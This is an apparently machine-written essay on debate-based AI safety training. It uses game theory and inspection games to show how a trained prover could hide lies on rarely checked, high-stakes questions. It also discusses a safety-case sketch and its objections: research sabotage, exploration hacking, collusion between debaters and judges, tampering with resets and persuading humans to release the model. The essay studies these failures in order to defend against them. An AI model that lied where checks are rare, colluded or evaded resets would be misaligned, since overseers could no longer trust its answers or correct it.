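The method removes each player's poor actions and scales up the probabilities of the others until they sum to 1. With $\epsilon=0.01$, it removes every action that falls more than 0.11 short of the best. Together, these actions can have at most one-eleventh of the probability, since otherwise they would lose the player more than 0.01 on average. But removing one player's actions also changes the other player's expected payoffs, and allowing for this raises the guaranteed slack to 0.51, which is almost useless. To guarantee a well-supported slack of 0.01, the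 original equilibrium needs a slack of about 0.000004.

*Computing Nash Equilibria* gives another conversion for two players with $n$ actions each, which starts from an ordinary slack of $\epsilon^2/(8n)$. For two actions and a target of 0.1, the starting slack is 0.000625. In a debate, $n$ would be the number of possible plans, which is far too large for this version to help. The formula from Daskalakis and colleagues does not depend on $n$.

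Either conversion produces a new pair of policies, but a developer deploys the pair that came out of training. The trained prover would be well-supported only if it gave zero probability to every answer that loses more than $\epsilon$. Training alone would not achieve this, because language models that sample their words give at least a tiny probability to almost any text. The developer would also need to filter out the poor answers.

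The definition of an action also matters. Suppose a prover always lies about password code, which comes up in 1 question in 10,000. If an action is a complete plan for answering every question, this plan scores within 0.0001 of the best one even when the critic catches every lie, so a well-supported equilibrium with that slack can include it. To exclude it, the condition has to apply to each question separately, after the question arrives.

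### Slack at the moment of decision

Mailath and colleagues make a similar change for games that unfold over time. Radner's definition already required strategies to be near-optimal after every history, meaning every possible course of play up to a given point. But it measured the gain from switching strategies by its discounted value at the start of the game, so a large loss late in the game could look negligible.

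In one of their examples, a single player can, in each period, either continue and lose nothing or stop and lose a point. Continuing forever is best. Suppose the player discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per period and plans to stop at period 44. Viewed from the start, the lost point is worth $0.9^{44}\approx0.0097$, so the plan qualifies as an approximate equilibrium with a slack of 0.01. When period 44 arrives, stopping still loses the player a full point.

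Their alternative, a contemporaneous perfect $\epsilon$-equilibrium, measures the loss at the moment when the player departs from the best course. Any tolerance below one point then rules out the plan to stop. It also rules out cooperation in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, if each loss is counted in points from that moment on rather than averaged over the whole game. In the final round, defecting gains at least 1 point whatever the other player does, so for any smaller tolerance a non-random player must defect. The same reasoning then applies to round 99, and so on back to the first.

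How long players can cooperate depends heavily on how gains are averaged. Mailath and colleagues note that Radner also considered measuring gains from the moment of decision, averaged over the remaining rounds. With a tolerance of 0.1, players could cooperate up to round 81 and defect afterwards, because a gain of 2 points spread over the 20 rounds from 81 to 100 is exactly 0.1 per round.

The rarity of a question reduces the weight of the prover's loss from lying about it, just as discounting reduces the weight of a later loss. Under a contemporaneous standard, the loss from lying about password code would count in full once the question came up, so the prover could no longer lie about that code every time to a critic that catches the lie.

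Whether this standard also excludes the never-checking critic depends on when the critic decides and what it knows. In the table, the critic chooses without seeing the answer, so it loses only 0.01 in expectation and still meets the standard. If it decides after seeing the answer and can recognise a lie, it loses the full point by staying silent, so it must expose each lie with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$. The prover could still lie at random on about 1% of questions, but the critic would catch almost all of those lies. Also requiring well-supported play at each decision would eliminate them.

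Real critics usually fall between these cases. A critic reading a claim that some code is safe doesn't know whether the claim is false until it checks. If 1% of such claims are false and the critic can't tell which, letting one pass still loses it only 0.01 on average. Mailath and colleagues' definition is for games in which players observe all earlier actions, but a critic often cannot observe whether an answer is false.

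Training is also demanding, because the critic must play well after every history, including debates that never arise between the trained players and so produce no reward signal for reinforcement learning. A developer could plant false answers so that the critic meets them often. Mailath and colleagues also mention a weaker condition, due to Watson, that requires near-optimal play only after histories that occur when both players follow their strategies. That is closer to what training measures, but a critic can meet it after losing its skill at exposing lies that the prover has stopped telling. Irving and colleagues described such a loss of skill as one way for debaters to fall back into lying.

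### When approximate play stays close to exact play

Debate is less vulnerable than the prisoner's dilemma to a jump like the one from 1 point per round to 3, which was possible because both players gained from it. Apart from length penalties, debaters compete for a fixed total, so they cannot both profit by colluding at the judge's expense. If the prover can secure an average of $v$ and the critic can hold it to $v$, the steps that led to the $2\alpha/\Delta$ bound also show that the prover's average reward lies between $v-\alpha$ and $v+\alpha$.

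In *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*, Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues study games in which every approximate equilibrium lies near a single exact equilibrium. They measure distance as the probability a player would have to move between actions to get from one to the other. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the distance is barely more than the slack. In rock-paper-scissors it is at most four times the slack, for slacks up to one-sixth. The game in the table has many exact equilibria, but each approximate equilibrium is still close to one of them. Its prover lies on at most $2\alpha$ of questions, and replacing that prover with an honest one while leaving the critic unchanged gives an exact equilibrium.

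Fudenberg and Levine (2008, reprinting work from 1983) show in *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* that the exact equilibria of endless games are limits of approximate equilibria of shortened games, as these games get longer and the slack shrinks to zero. Radner's cooperation is therefore close to an exact equilibrium, but of the endless game. *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Levine 1986) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for equilibria of a game to arise in this way from games with fewer strategies. For a fixed game in which the distant future matters little, Mailath and colleagues prove that if approximate equilibria converge as their slack shrinks to zero, the limit is an exact equilibrium. But training stops at some positive slack, and Daskalakis and colleagues caution that an approximate equilibrium at a given slack may not be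 close to any exact one.

A strict reward gap limits how often a player can depart from the better strategy in an approximate equilibrium. In Awasthi and colleagues' simplest game, each player has a dominant strategy that earns one point more than the alternative, whatever the other player does, so each can depart from it with a probability no greater than the slack. The same is true of the prisoner's dilemma played once, where a slack of 0.02 allows cooperation at most 2% of the time. Over 100 rounds, defection loses this advantage in every round but the last, because the threat of punishment makes it unprofitable.

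In the table, honesty is never worse than lying, but it is strictly better only if the critic checks. Suppose the judge catches a fifth of lies on its own. Lying then earns the prover at least 0.2 less than honesty on average, whatever the critic does, so a well-supported equilibrium with a slack below 0.2 contains no lying. Now suppose a badly trained critic never checks and has a shortfall of 0.3. In the original game, a prover with no shortfall could lie to this critic on 30% of questions, but with the judge catching a fifth of lies, a prover with a shortfall of 0.001 can lie on at most $0.001/0.2=0.5\%$.

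## Lying with small probability when checks are random

Checking an answer usually takes resources, such as money to pay human auditors or computing time for a critic that traces a program step by step. When it does, a prover may lie on a small, random share of questions even if both players play exactly optimally. The standard model of this situation is the inspection game, in which one player can break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

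### Why both players randomise

The study of inspection games began in the 1960s with arms control, as Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) recount in *Inspection Games*. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

In a simple version, a country hides one nuclear test among 100 tremors, and the inspector can investigate only one. If the inspector picks a tremor at random, the chance of catching the test is 1%, even if the country watches for the inspection and adjusts its timing. If the country also picks at random, no inspection schedule does better than 1%. Any pattern in either player's choice would help the other player.

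That country is bound to cheat, but a prover can also be honest. Suppose the prover gets 0 for an honest answer, gains $g$ from an unchecked lie, and loses $L$ if the inspector catches it lying. The inspector loses $c$ by checking, which always exposes a lie, and loses $h > c$ by missing a lie. The inspector chooses whether to check without knowing if the answer is true. Each cell lists the prover's reward first.

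| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Prover is honest | $0,\ -c$ | $0,\ 0$ |
| Prover lies | $-L,\ -c$ | $g,\ -h$ |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the prover always lied, the inspector would always check, and the prover would then do better to be honest. But an inspector facing an honest prover would do better not to check, which would make lying profitable again. In equilibrium, both players must therefore randomise, which each will do only if its two options have the same expected payoff.

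Let $q$ be the probability of a check. The prover is indifferent between honesty and lying when

$$(1-q)\,g-qL=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{g}{g+L}.$$

The inspector loses $c$ by checking and $\gamma h$ on average by not checking, where $\gamma$ is the dishonesty rate. It is indifferent when

$$\gamma=\frac{c}{h}.$$

With $c=1$ and $h=50$, the prover lies on 2% of questions. The inspector would stop checking if the prover lied less often, and would check everything if it lied more often. In the earlier game, a small penalty for checking made it optimal for the critic never to check at this same threshold.

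The formula for the prover's lying rate does not include the prover's own rewards. So with $g=1$, 200 of 10,000 answers are lies under each of the three penalties compared.

| Penalty for a caught lie ($L$) | Share of answers checked | Dishonesty rate | Lies caught, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 2% | 40 |
| 9 | 10% | 2% | 20 |
| 99 | 1% | 2% | 2 |

Harsher penalties reduce checking and leave lying unchanged. Because the inspector needs fewer checks to keep the prover indifferent, more of the lies go undetected. The inspector still loses an average of 1 per answer in all three rows, because it loses less on checks but more on missed lies. To reduce lying, the inspector has to lose less from each check or more from each missed lie. Lowering $c$ to 0.25, for instance, reduces the lying rate to 0.5%. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, uses the term "strategic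 incentive effect" for this pattern, in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

The $\alpha/\Delta$ bound doesn't limit lying here. At the equilibrium rate of checking, lying and honesty earn the same reward, so the reward gap $\Delta$ is zero. If the inspector can't tell the questions apart, the equilibrium fixes only the overall rate of lying, so all the lies could fall on the same 2% of questions.

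### An inspector who commits to a rate

The result changes if the inspector announces a checking rate and has to keep to it. Michael Maschler proposed a leadership method for solving the inspector's problem in 1966, and Avenhaus and colleagues argue that leadership applies naturally to inspection. The inspector becomes the leader in a Stackelberg game, and the prover responds to a checking rate that no longer depends on how often the prover lies.

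Commitment can help even if the inspector checks no more often than before. Von Stengel (2016) generalises Dresher's game in *Recursive inspection games* and finds that if the inspector commits to the random schedule it would use without commitment, the other player, who would otherwise mix legal and illegal actions, obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. But at exactly the equilibrium checking rate in the game above, a prover earns the same by lying as by being honest, so its honesty depends on how it breaks the tie. A slightly higher rate makes honesty strictly best.

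For a near-optimal prover, a slightly higher rate is not enough. With a fixed rate $q$ above $g/(g+L)$, each lie loses the prover

$$\Delta=qL-(1-q)\,g=q(g+L)-g,$$

and by the $\alpha/\Delta$ bound the prover can lie at a rate of up to

$$\gamma=\frac{\alpha}{q(g+L)-g}.$$

The table uses $g=1$, $L=4$, $c=1$, $h=50$ and $\alpha=0.001$. The last column is the inspector's average loss per answer, including checks and missed lies, if the prover lies as often as the limit allows.

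| Committed checking rate ($q$) | Reward gap | Limit on lying | Inspector's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.05 | 2% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.40 |
| 29% | 0.45 | 0.22% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.07% | 0.52 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 0.025% | 1.00 |

Against a perfectly optimal prover, the inspector would check 21% of answers or even less and lose about 0.2 per answer. Against this near-optimal prover, checking 21% is no better than making no commitment, because the prover can still lie on 2% of questions. The inspector loses least by checking about 29%. At exactly 20%, nothing limits how often the prover lies, and at 19% the prover's highest-reward policy is to lie every time, so the inspector loses more than 40 per answer. An inspector that is unsure of $g$ or $L$ therefore has a further reason to stay well above the threshold.

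When the inspector commits to a checking rate, harsher penalties lower the limit on how often the prover lies. At a checking rate of 25%, raising $L$ from 4 to 9 increases the gap between the expected payoffs of honesty and lying from 0.25 to 1.5. This lowers the limit from 0.4% to 0.07%, provided training still reaches the same shortfall from optimal play.

Mistaken accusations weaken the incentive to be honest. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a book chapter, criticizes simple zero-sum models for leaving out false alarms, which both players want to avoid, and the option of behaving legally. If a check wrongly convicts an honest answer with probability $f$, an honest prover loses $qfL$ on average, and the gap shrinks to $q(g+L-fL)-g$. With $g=1$, $q=0.25$ and $L=4$, raising $f$ from 0 to 0.1 reduces the gap from 0.25 to 0.15 and raises the limit on lying from 0.4% to about 0.67%.

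A training pipeline with a fixed audit rate resembles an inspector who commits to an inspection rate in advance. The developer sets the rate before the run starts, and the training code sends that share of answers to the auditors however honest the prover becomes. The prover doesn't need to be told the rate, because the audits lower the average reward for lying, and training responds to that average.

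The resemblance ends if the audit rate depends on the prover's behavior. A developer gives up the commitment by cutting the audit budget after seeing few lies, or by handing the checks to a critic that loses reward for each check and learns alongside the prover. With such a critic, the prover's lying rate can settle near $c/h$ even when training is excellent.

The audit rate also has to meet the threshold for each kind of question the prover can distinguish. Suppose half of the questions are about code and half ask for essays, and auditors check 50% of the code and none of the essays. The overall rate is 25%, which is above the threshold, but the prover can lie in an essay for a payoff of 1 with no risk.

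### Laboratory inspection games

Experiments with people test whether imperfect optimisers behave as the equilibrium predicts. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, notes that many field studies failed to find that harsher punishment reduces crime. He suggests that the inspection game could explain this, because law enforcers also respond to harsher punishment, by checking less.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, ran the game with 196 people in a laboratory at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds as either potential thieves or inspectors. In each round, the software randomly grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors. A potential thief who stole gained 5 points, and the other potential thief lost 10. An inspector could spend 5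 points to check one person and earned 10 if that person had stolen.

The penalty for being caught stealing was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 points in the other 15. Half of the sessions began with the low penalty and half with the high one. Thieves kept the 5 points they had taken even when caught, so in the notation above $g=5$ and $L$ was 1 or 20. The equilibrium inspection rate was therefore $5/6$, or 83%, with the low penalty and $5/25$, or 20%, with the high one. The equilibrium theft rate was 50% in both cases, because the inspectors' cost and reward never changed.

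The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| Penalty | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (played first) | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 25 (played second) | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 25 (played first) | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| 6 (played second) | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

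Inspectors checked less when the penalty was high, as the theory predicts, but they cut inspections by much too little. Theft fell by roughly 20 percentage points under the high penalty, although the theory predicts no change. The two errors are consistent with each other, because inspectors checked too often under the high penalty, so stealing lost money on average, and too rarely under the low penalty, so it made money.

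Rauhut and Junker then simulated the experiment with simple artificial players that estimated the other side's behaviour from past rounds. When the players' decisions had no randomness, theft and inspection rates swung around the equilibrium and, on average, a harsher penalty reduced only inspections. Adding noise to the decisions damped the swings and made the harsher penalty deter theft. The simulation came closest to the human results when noise made up about half of each decision. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime only because people are not fully rational.

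This suggests that the exact equilibrium may poorly predict how a penalty affects a trained prover, even if the inspector adapts. The size of the effect can't be estimated from this experiment, because participants had 15 rounds to adjust to each penalty, whereas a model may train on millions of questions, and the errors left after training may not resemble evenly spread noise.

The participants also differed widely. In Rauhut and Junker's statistical model, someone one standard deviation more inclined to steal than average had about three times the odds of stealing. A group with a 50% theft rate can therefore include people who steal nearly every time and people who hardly ever do. The equilibrium also applies to such a group, since an inspector who meets strangers at random cares only about the average theft rate. But a developer usually deploys copies of a single policy, and the experiment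 provides no evidence on whether that policy's lies would be spread evenly over questions or concentrated on a few.

The equilibrium dishonesty rate also depends on what the inspector receives or pays after a check. In the games so far, the inspector did not collect the penalty for a lie. If it collects a fine of $F$ for every lie it catches, checks become more worthwhile and the rate falls to $c/(h+F)$. With $c=1$, $h=50$ and $F=50$, it drops from 2% to 1%. If the inspector instead pays a bonus of $B$ whenever a check finds an honest answer, checks become less worthwhile and the rate rises to $(c+B)/(h+B)$. With the same $c$ and $h$, a bonus of 1 would raise it from 2% to 3.9%.

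*Encouraging compliance* (2014) reports an experiment on fines for breaking rules and bonuses for following them. Standard theory predicts that the fines reduce violations and the bonuses increase them. In the experiment, the fines did reduce violations.

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues studied a repeated version, in which an employee either works or shirks and an employer decides whether to inspect. After seeing each round's pay-offs, employers could punish or reward the employee. When they could do so only after inspecting, punishments and rewards reduced shirking equally well. When they could also do so without inspecting, rewards worked better, and employers who could both punish and reward relied mainly on rewards.

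These results are harder to apply to training. A worker who meets the same employer again can repay generosity or hold a grudge. If training scores each answer separately, a reward for one answer can make the prover more honest in the next only by changing the policy that produces both.

### The Danish tax audits

Taxpayers face a real inspection game for much higher stakes. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the others. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

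The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the tax authority. On income that only the taxpayer reported, evasion was substantial. Because third parties reported most income, the overall evasion rate was modest. Earlier audits and threatening letters changed how much self-reported income people declared, but had no effect on how much third-party-reported income they declared.

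In inspection-game terms, an employer's report works like a check on nearly every tax return, and taxpayers know in advance which income it covers. They evade tax on income that is unlikely to be checked, much like the prover that is honest about code and lies in its essays. The overall evasion rate would have been a poor guide to how honestly taxpayers declare either kind of income.

Random assignment makes the evidence on audits and letters strong, because the groups should otherwise have been alike. The evidence on third-party reporting is weaker as a test of cause and effect, because income types weren't randomly assigned and people who earn a lot of self-reported income may differ in other ways. The audits also counted only the evasion that auditors found, so actual evasion may have been higher.

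The Danish evidence supports the prediction that a trained prover may concentrate its dishonest answers on questions where it can recognise that checks are rare. How often it would lie on those questions depends on its rewards and training, and tax returns contain no information about either. The letters are an even less reliable guide, because they worked on people who could read a threat, believe it and worry about it. A developer could put the same warning in a model's prompt, but only tests on the model would show whether it had any effect.

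## Where the remaining dishonesty goes: hard questions and high stakes

Lies that survive training can do more or less harm depending on which questions they affect. One way to find the worst case is to treat the training shortfall as a limit on total lost reward and ask how an adversary would distribute that loss across questions.

### Spending the shortfall

Hold the critic fixed again, but let the reward gap differ from question to question, and write it $\Delta(x)$. If lying never earns more than honesty, the steps that led to the $\alpha/\Delta$ bound now give

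$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\ell(x)\,\Delta(x)\big]\;\le\;\alpha,$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the probability of a dishonest answer to $x$. Let $s(x)$ be the harm that a dishonest answer to $x$ does, in whatever unit the developer cares about. The policy's average harm is then $\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)\,s(x)]$.

Suppose an adversary picks the most harmful policy within this budget. Raising the probability of lying on $x$ by a small amount $\delta$ uses up $\mu(x)\Delta(x)\delta$ of the budget and adds $\mu(x)s(x)\delta$ of harm, so the harm per unit of lost reward is $s(x)/\Delta(x)$. The worst policy lies on questions in decreasing order of this ratio, starting with those that have high stakes and a small reward gap, until it has used up $\alpha$.

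The frequency $\mu(x)$ cancels out of the ratio because a lie on a rare question loses little reward on average but also does its harm rarely. Rarity still matters because a tiny budget is enough for lies on every question of a rare kind, such as the 100 password changes among the earlier million questions.

The table adds two other kinds of question to those 100. The harm figures are in arbitrary units.

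| Kind of question | Number per million | Harm per lie | Reward gap | Harm per point of reward | Average reward lost by always lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password code | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Hard research claims | 9,900 | 50 | 0.1 | 500 | 0.00099 |
| Routine changes | 990,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.495 |

With $\alpha=0.01$, the adversary's policy lies about all of the password code and all of the research claims, which uses about a tenth of the budget. The rest covers 17,820 lies about routine changes. The total harm is about 1.51 million units per million questions, almost all of it from the 10,000 questions in the first two rows. A policy with the same shortfall that lies with equal probability on every question does about 50,000 units of harm, a thirtieth as much. The two policies have similar dishonesty rates, 2.8% and 2.0%.

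Better training reduces the harm from evenly spread lies much more than the harm from the adversary's policy. If $\alpha$ falls to 0.001, the evenly spread lies do a tenth of the harm they did before, but the adversary's policy still does 1.45 million units, only 4% less. The shortfall must be below 0.0001 before the password code is safe from a policy that always lies about it.

A real policy would come near this worst case only if it could recognise grave questions and were disposed to lie when answering them. UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) makes a related point in its 2025 research agenda. Standard learning theory treats the few failures that remain after training as randomly distributed, whereas the worst case for safety is an advanced model that controls where they occur.

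### Errors that gather without any strategy

Errors can also concentrate on hard questions, regardless of the stakes, for reasons other than dishonesty. Where the judge is weak, the gap $\Delta(x)$ is small and training does little to correct a wrong answer. Where the model is weak too, it may never produce the right answer for training to reward.

Suppose 10,000 of the million questions are hard, 100 of the hard ones are grave, and a model gets 3,000 hard questions wrong and no others. If its errors are innocent and stakes are unrelated to difficulty within this group, about 30 of them fall on grave questions. A second model that lies on all 100 grave questions and gets 2,900 of the other hard questions wrong has the same overall error rate, 0.3%. A developer could tell the two models apart by comparing their error rates on grave questions and equally hard trivial ones. The first model is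 wrong on about 30% of both, and the second on 100% of the grave questions and 29% of the others. But this test requires the correct answers to hard questions, and developers use debate because they lack those answers.

Innocent errors can still be serious, since a question may be both high-stakes and hard. UK AISI expects accidental mistakes to do less damage than intentional ones, and lists a formal version of this intuition among its open problems. If someone could prove it, a debate protocol might need weaker assumptions to avoid deliberate errors than to avoid all errors.

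### When an average is enough

Where the lies occur matters less if no small number of answers can do much damage. Christiano, one of debate's original proposers, defined this low-stakes setting in 2021 using three quantities, and Buhl and colleagues build on his definition. $H$ is the most that any single decision can change the total value achieved. $T$ is the number of decisions the system makes. The retraining delay, $k$, is the number of decisions before the developer can train the system on the results of an earlier one. Stakes are low if $Hk$, the most the system can lose before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

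With a perfect training objective, the system's total loss compared with an aligned system would be

$$O\big(Hk\sqrt{T}\big),$$

meaning at most some fixed multiple of $Hk\sqrt{T}$. If that multiple is 1, $H=1$ and $k=100$, a million decisions could lose 100,000 units in total, or 0.1 each. A hundred million decisions could lose a million units, or only 0.01 each. The total keeps growing, but the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

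The argument starts by splitting the total loss into separate losses for each decision. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total value if the system gives output $y$ at decision $t$ and an aligned system makes every later decision. Write $y_t$ for the actual output and $y_t^*$ for the aligned one. If the system gives $y_t$ and an aligned system then takes over, the aligned system's next output is $y_{t+1}^*$, so $U_t(y_t)=U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. The intermediate terms cancel, and the total loss is

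$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

Each term is at most $H$, so the sum could be as large as $HT$. Online learning, in which the model keeps training on the questions it meets while in use, is supposed to do much better. Suppose that the loss on each decision is a convex function of the model's weights, roughly a single bowl with no false bottoms. Let $D$ be the distance from the starting weights to the aligned model's weights, $G$ the steepest slope, and $\eta$ the size of each training step. A standard result for gradient descent then limits the total loss to

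$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta\,G^2T}{2}.$$

The first term is limited because each costly mistake moves the weights towards the aligned ones, which are only a distance $D$ away. The second term allows for overshooting at each step. Choosing $\eta=D/(G\sqrt{T})$ balances the two and gives $DG\sqrt{T}$. Since the slope grows in proportion to the stakes, this is a multiple of $H\sqrt{T}$. To allow for the delay, we can have $k$ learners take turns, so that each sees the result of its last decision before making the next. Each loses up to a multiple of $H\sqrt{T/k}$, so together they lose up to a multiple of $H\sqrt{kT}$, which is within the stated bound.

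The proof assumes that the loss is convex. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so gradient descent could settle in a poor local minimum, and the proof fails. A weaker claim might be enough, because the model only needs to be compared with the best model that training can find. If gradient descent is poor at finding good models, aligned and misaligned systems will both fall short of their potential. But the developer would then have to show that training finds an aligned model about as easily as a misaligned one, which the bound does not establish.

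On Filan's AI alignment podcast AXRP, Christiano said he expects constant retraining to give a good outcome if the reward function is good enough and the decisions are low-stakes, even though the system may behave badly for a while in unfamiliar situations. He called this a useful part of the problem to work on first, and said it leaves out fast-acting catastrophes. Low stakes are not enough if the reward function is bad. When alignment fails, he pictures by default a world that gradually drifts off course while people understand less and less of what is happening. Many decisions that each do little damage can cause this.

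### An error rate that stays above zero

Debate training does not supply a perfect objective, so the safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues starts from an error rate, $\varepsilon'$. (This is the dishonesty rate $\gamma$ in different notation, and differs from the $\epsilon$ that measures slack in an equilibrium.) They argue that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, and that in any such equilibrium the system is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of questions. Online training then keeps the error rate during use below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$. Finally, they argue that the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that rate.

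If each remaining error loses up to $H$, then $T$ decisions lose up to $H\varepsilon'T$, and the bound in the sketch becomes

$$O\big(Hk\sqrt{T}+H\varepsilon'T\big).$$

The new term is linear in $T$ because more experience does not remove errors that the training game allows. The table shows how the two terms grow for $H=1$, $k=100$ and $\varepsilon'=0.01$, ignoring constant factors.

| Decisions ($T$) | Loss while learning, $Hk\sqrt{T}$ | Loss from remaining errors, $H\varepsilon'T$ | Sum per decision |
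|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.11 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 million | 0.02 |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 100 million | 0.011 |

The terms are equal at $T=(k/\varepsilon')^2$. Beyond that point, faster retraining hardly helps, and the average loss per decision approaches $H\varepsilon'$. A developer can lower this loss further only by improving the judge, the rules or the training, or by lowering the stakes.

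The sketch lowers the stakes by restricting where the system can act. A copy of the model works on AI research in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it might do one to two weeks of human work. It sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The developers use debate to evaluate every action and retrain the model every $k$ steps. Before anyone uses the paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, and the paper has to pass every time.

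### Counting the bad actions

Buhl and colleagues base a safety argument on the error rate and $Z$, the fewest individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. In their main example, the outcome is research sabotage, and bad actions include faking data, designing a misleading experiment and putting a false claim in the paper. A developer would estimate $Z$ by imagining how an attacker could get a false paper past the checks, then calculate how likely the system is to take that many bad actions in one run, given the error rate $\varepsilon$ and the number of actions $n$.

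Suppose that a run has $n=1{,}000$ actions, that each is bad with probability $\varepsilon=0.01$, and that sabotage needs $Z=30$. The expected number of bad actions is 10. If errors are independent, the number $X$ of bad actions follows a binomial distribution, and

$$\Pr[X\ge 30]=\sum_{j=30}^{1000}\binom{1000}{j}(0.01)^j(0.99)^{1000-j}\approx 2\times10^{-7}.$$

This is about 1 in 5 million runs. Now suppose the model behaves perfectly in 99% of runs and takes only bad actions in the other 1%. The error rate is still 1%, but the chance of sabotage is 1% per run, about 50,000 times higher. An adversary could raise it further by taking exactly 30 bad actions in a randomly chosen third of runs and none in the others. That also averages 10 per run, but one run in three ends in sabotage. By Markov's inequality, the chance of reaching $Z$ is at most $n\varepsilon/Z$, so no arrangement with the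 same average can make sabotage more likely than this.

An error rate averaged over many runs therefore cannot support the figure of 1 in 5 million without evidence that errors are close to independent. If the developer could guarantee that no run had an error rate above 1%, sabotage in a single run would be impossible, since it takes 30 bad actions, three times the limit.

Errors could also add up across runs. The resets are meant to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the model might interfere with them. With 10 errors per run, three connected runs would reach 30. They also mention that copies of the model could coordinate without communicating, because they tend to make the same choices. For example, separate runs could each slant their results towards the same false conclusion.

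$Z$ may also change, because online training can make the model more capable, and a more capable model may need fewer bad actions. A model could also do damage through true but misleading statements, which do not count as errors. UK AISI describes a related problem in open-ended tasks, which have so many acceptable answers that a model could pick one that leaves room for a later attack. It proposes research on search methods that choose randomly among acceptable answers. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases more generally for concentrating on the decision to deploy and paying too little attention to hazards over a system's whole life.

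### Whether severe errors are rarer

The calculation treats every error as if it had the worst possible result. Buhl and colleagues make this assumption because they have no good way to tell where the reward signal fails or what the resulting errors would do. They regard the assumption as equivalent to facing a maximally competent adversary.

They also suggest, more optimistically, that human judges may be less likely to make mistakes when the consequences are severe, so that the errors left after training are mostly inconsequential. In that case, a proof that the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ would be a reason to put significant weight on the system being broadly aligned, or at least not egregiously misaligned. They call this view plausible but give no data for it.

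Judging grave questions more carefully does much less against strategic lies than against mistakes. If judges are more accurate on these questions, $\Delta(x)$ rises with $s(x)$, and innocent errors caused by the judge's confusion should become rarer where they matter most. But with rewards between 0 and 1, the gap $\Delta(x)$ cannot exceed 1, however grave the question. In the earlier table, the judge is already perfect on password code, and an adversary can still lie about all of it for a loss of 0.0001.

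Judges may also find high-stakes questions harder. A commenter on UK AISI's online version of the sketch argued that the most important questions for such a system might be whether to deploy its successor or whether to adopt a new form of governance. Answering them would mean predicting how a very complex world will respond, and the commenter could not see how a debate would come close to proving an answer. If the commenter is right, high stakes often coincide with small gaps, and both make the ratio $s(x)/\Delta(x)$ large.

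### Objections and replies

Other comments on the UK AISI post concern whether a developer could know how large the budget is. One commenter expected debaters to keep improving with further training, so developers would have no clear sign that play had become good enough. The commenter also argued that ruling out exploration hacking in every case would require a way to make the model reveal anything it knows that humans can verify, even a password too long to find by trial and error, and considered this almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. The objection is strongest for worst-case guarantees. The commenter thought developers could manage some kinds of exploration hacking at some levels of capability.

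Several commenters worried that the models would collude. The authors replied that a critic gives up reward when it deliberately overlooks a flaw, so evidence that neither player could gain much by exploring other strategies would also be evidence against collusion. They admitted that they don't yet know how to get such evidence. They also acknowledged that they had said little about collusion between a debater and the judge, though a less capable judge model might be unable to collude.

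This reply works better for frequent collusion than for rare collusion. A critic that never challenges lies about password code loses only 0.0001 in average reward. A developer would need on the order of 25 million debates to detect a gain that small from a better critic's average win rate, unless the test deliberately sampled the relevant questions.

One sceptic expected the models to persuade a human to release them, and doubted that very capable debaters would settle on conveying difficult truths when they could compete to manipulate the judge. The authors agreed that the low-stakes argument was the weakest part of the sketch. They said they had underemphasised the chance that the deployment rules would fail, for example because the agent persuades people or tampers with the online training. They called the argument a stop-gap, since they ultimately want to deal with high-stakes settings.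 They were unsure what would happen with manipulation, but thought honesty had a better chance in debates that focus on one sub-claim at a time, because a single exposed inconsistency can lose the debate.

Another objection was that debates could put questions to judges, human or simulated, unlike any they had handled before. The authors broadly shared this concern. They hoped to design protocols that report uncertainty when questions are too different from those people usually get right. They conceded that if the important questions were that different, the method might not be competitive with less cautious ones. A protocol that declines to answer avoids an error but doesn't help with the question.

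### Weighting questions by their stakes

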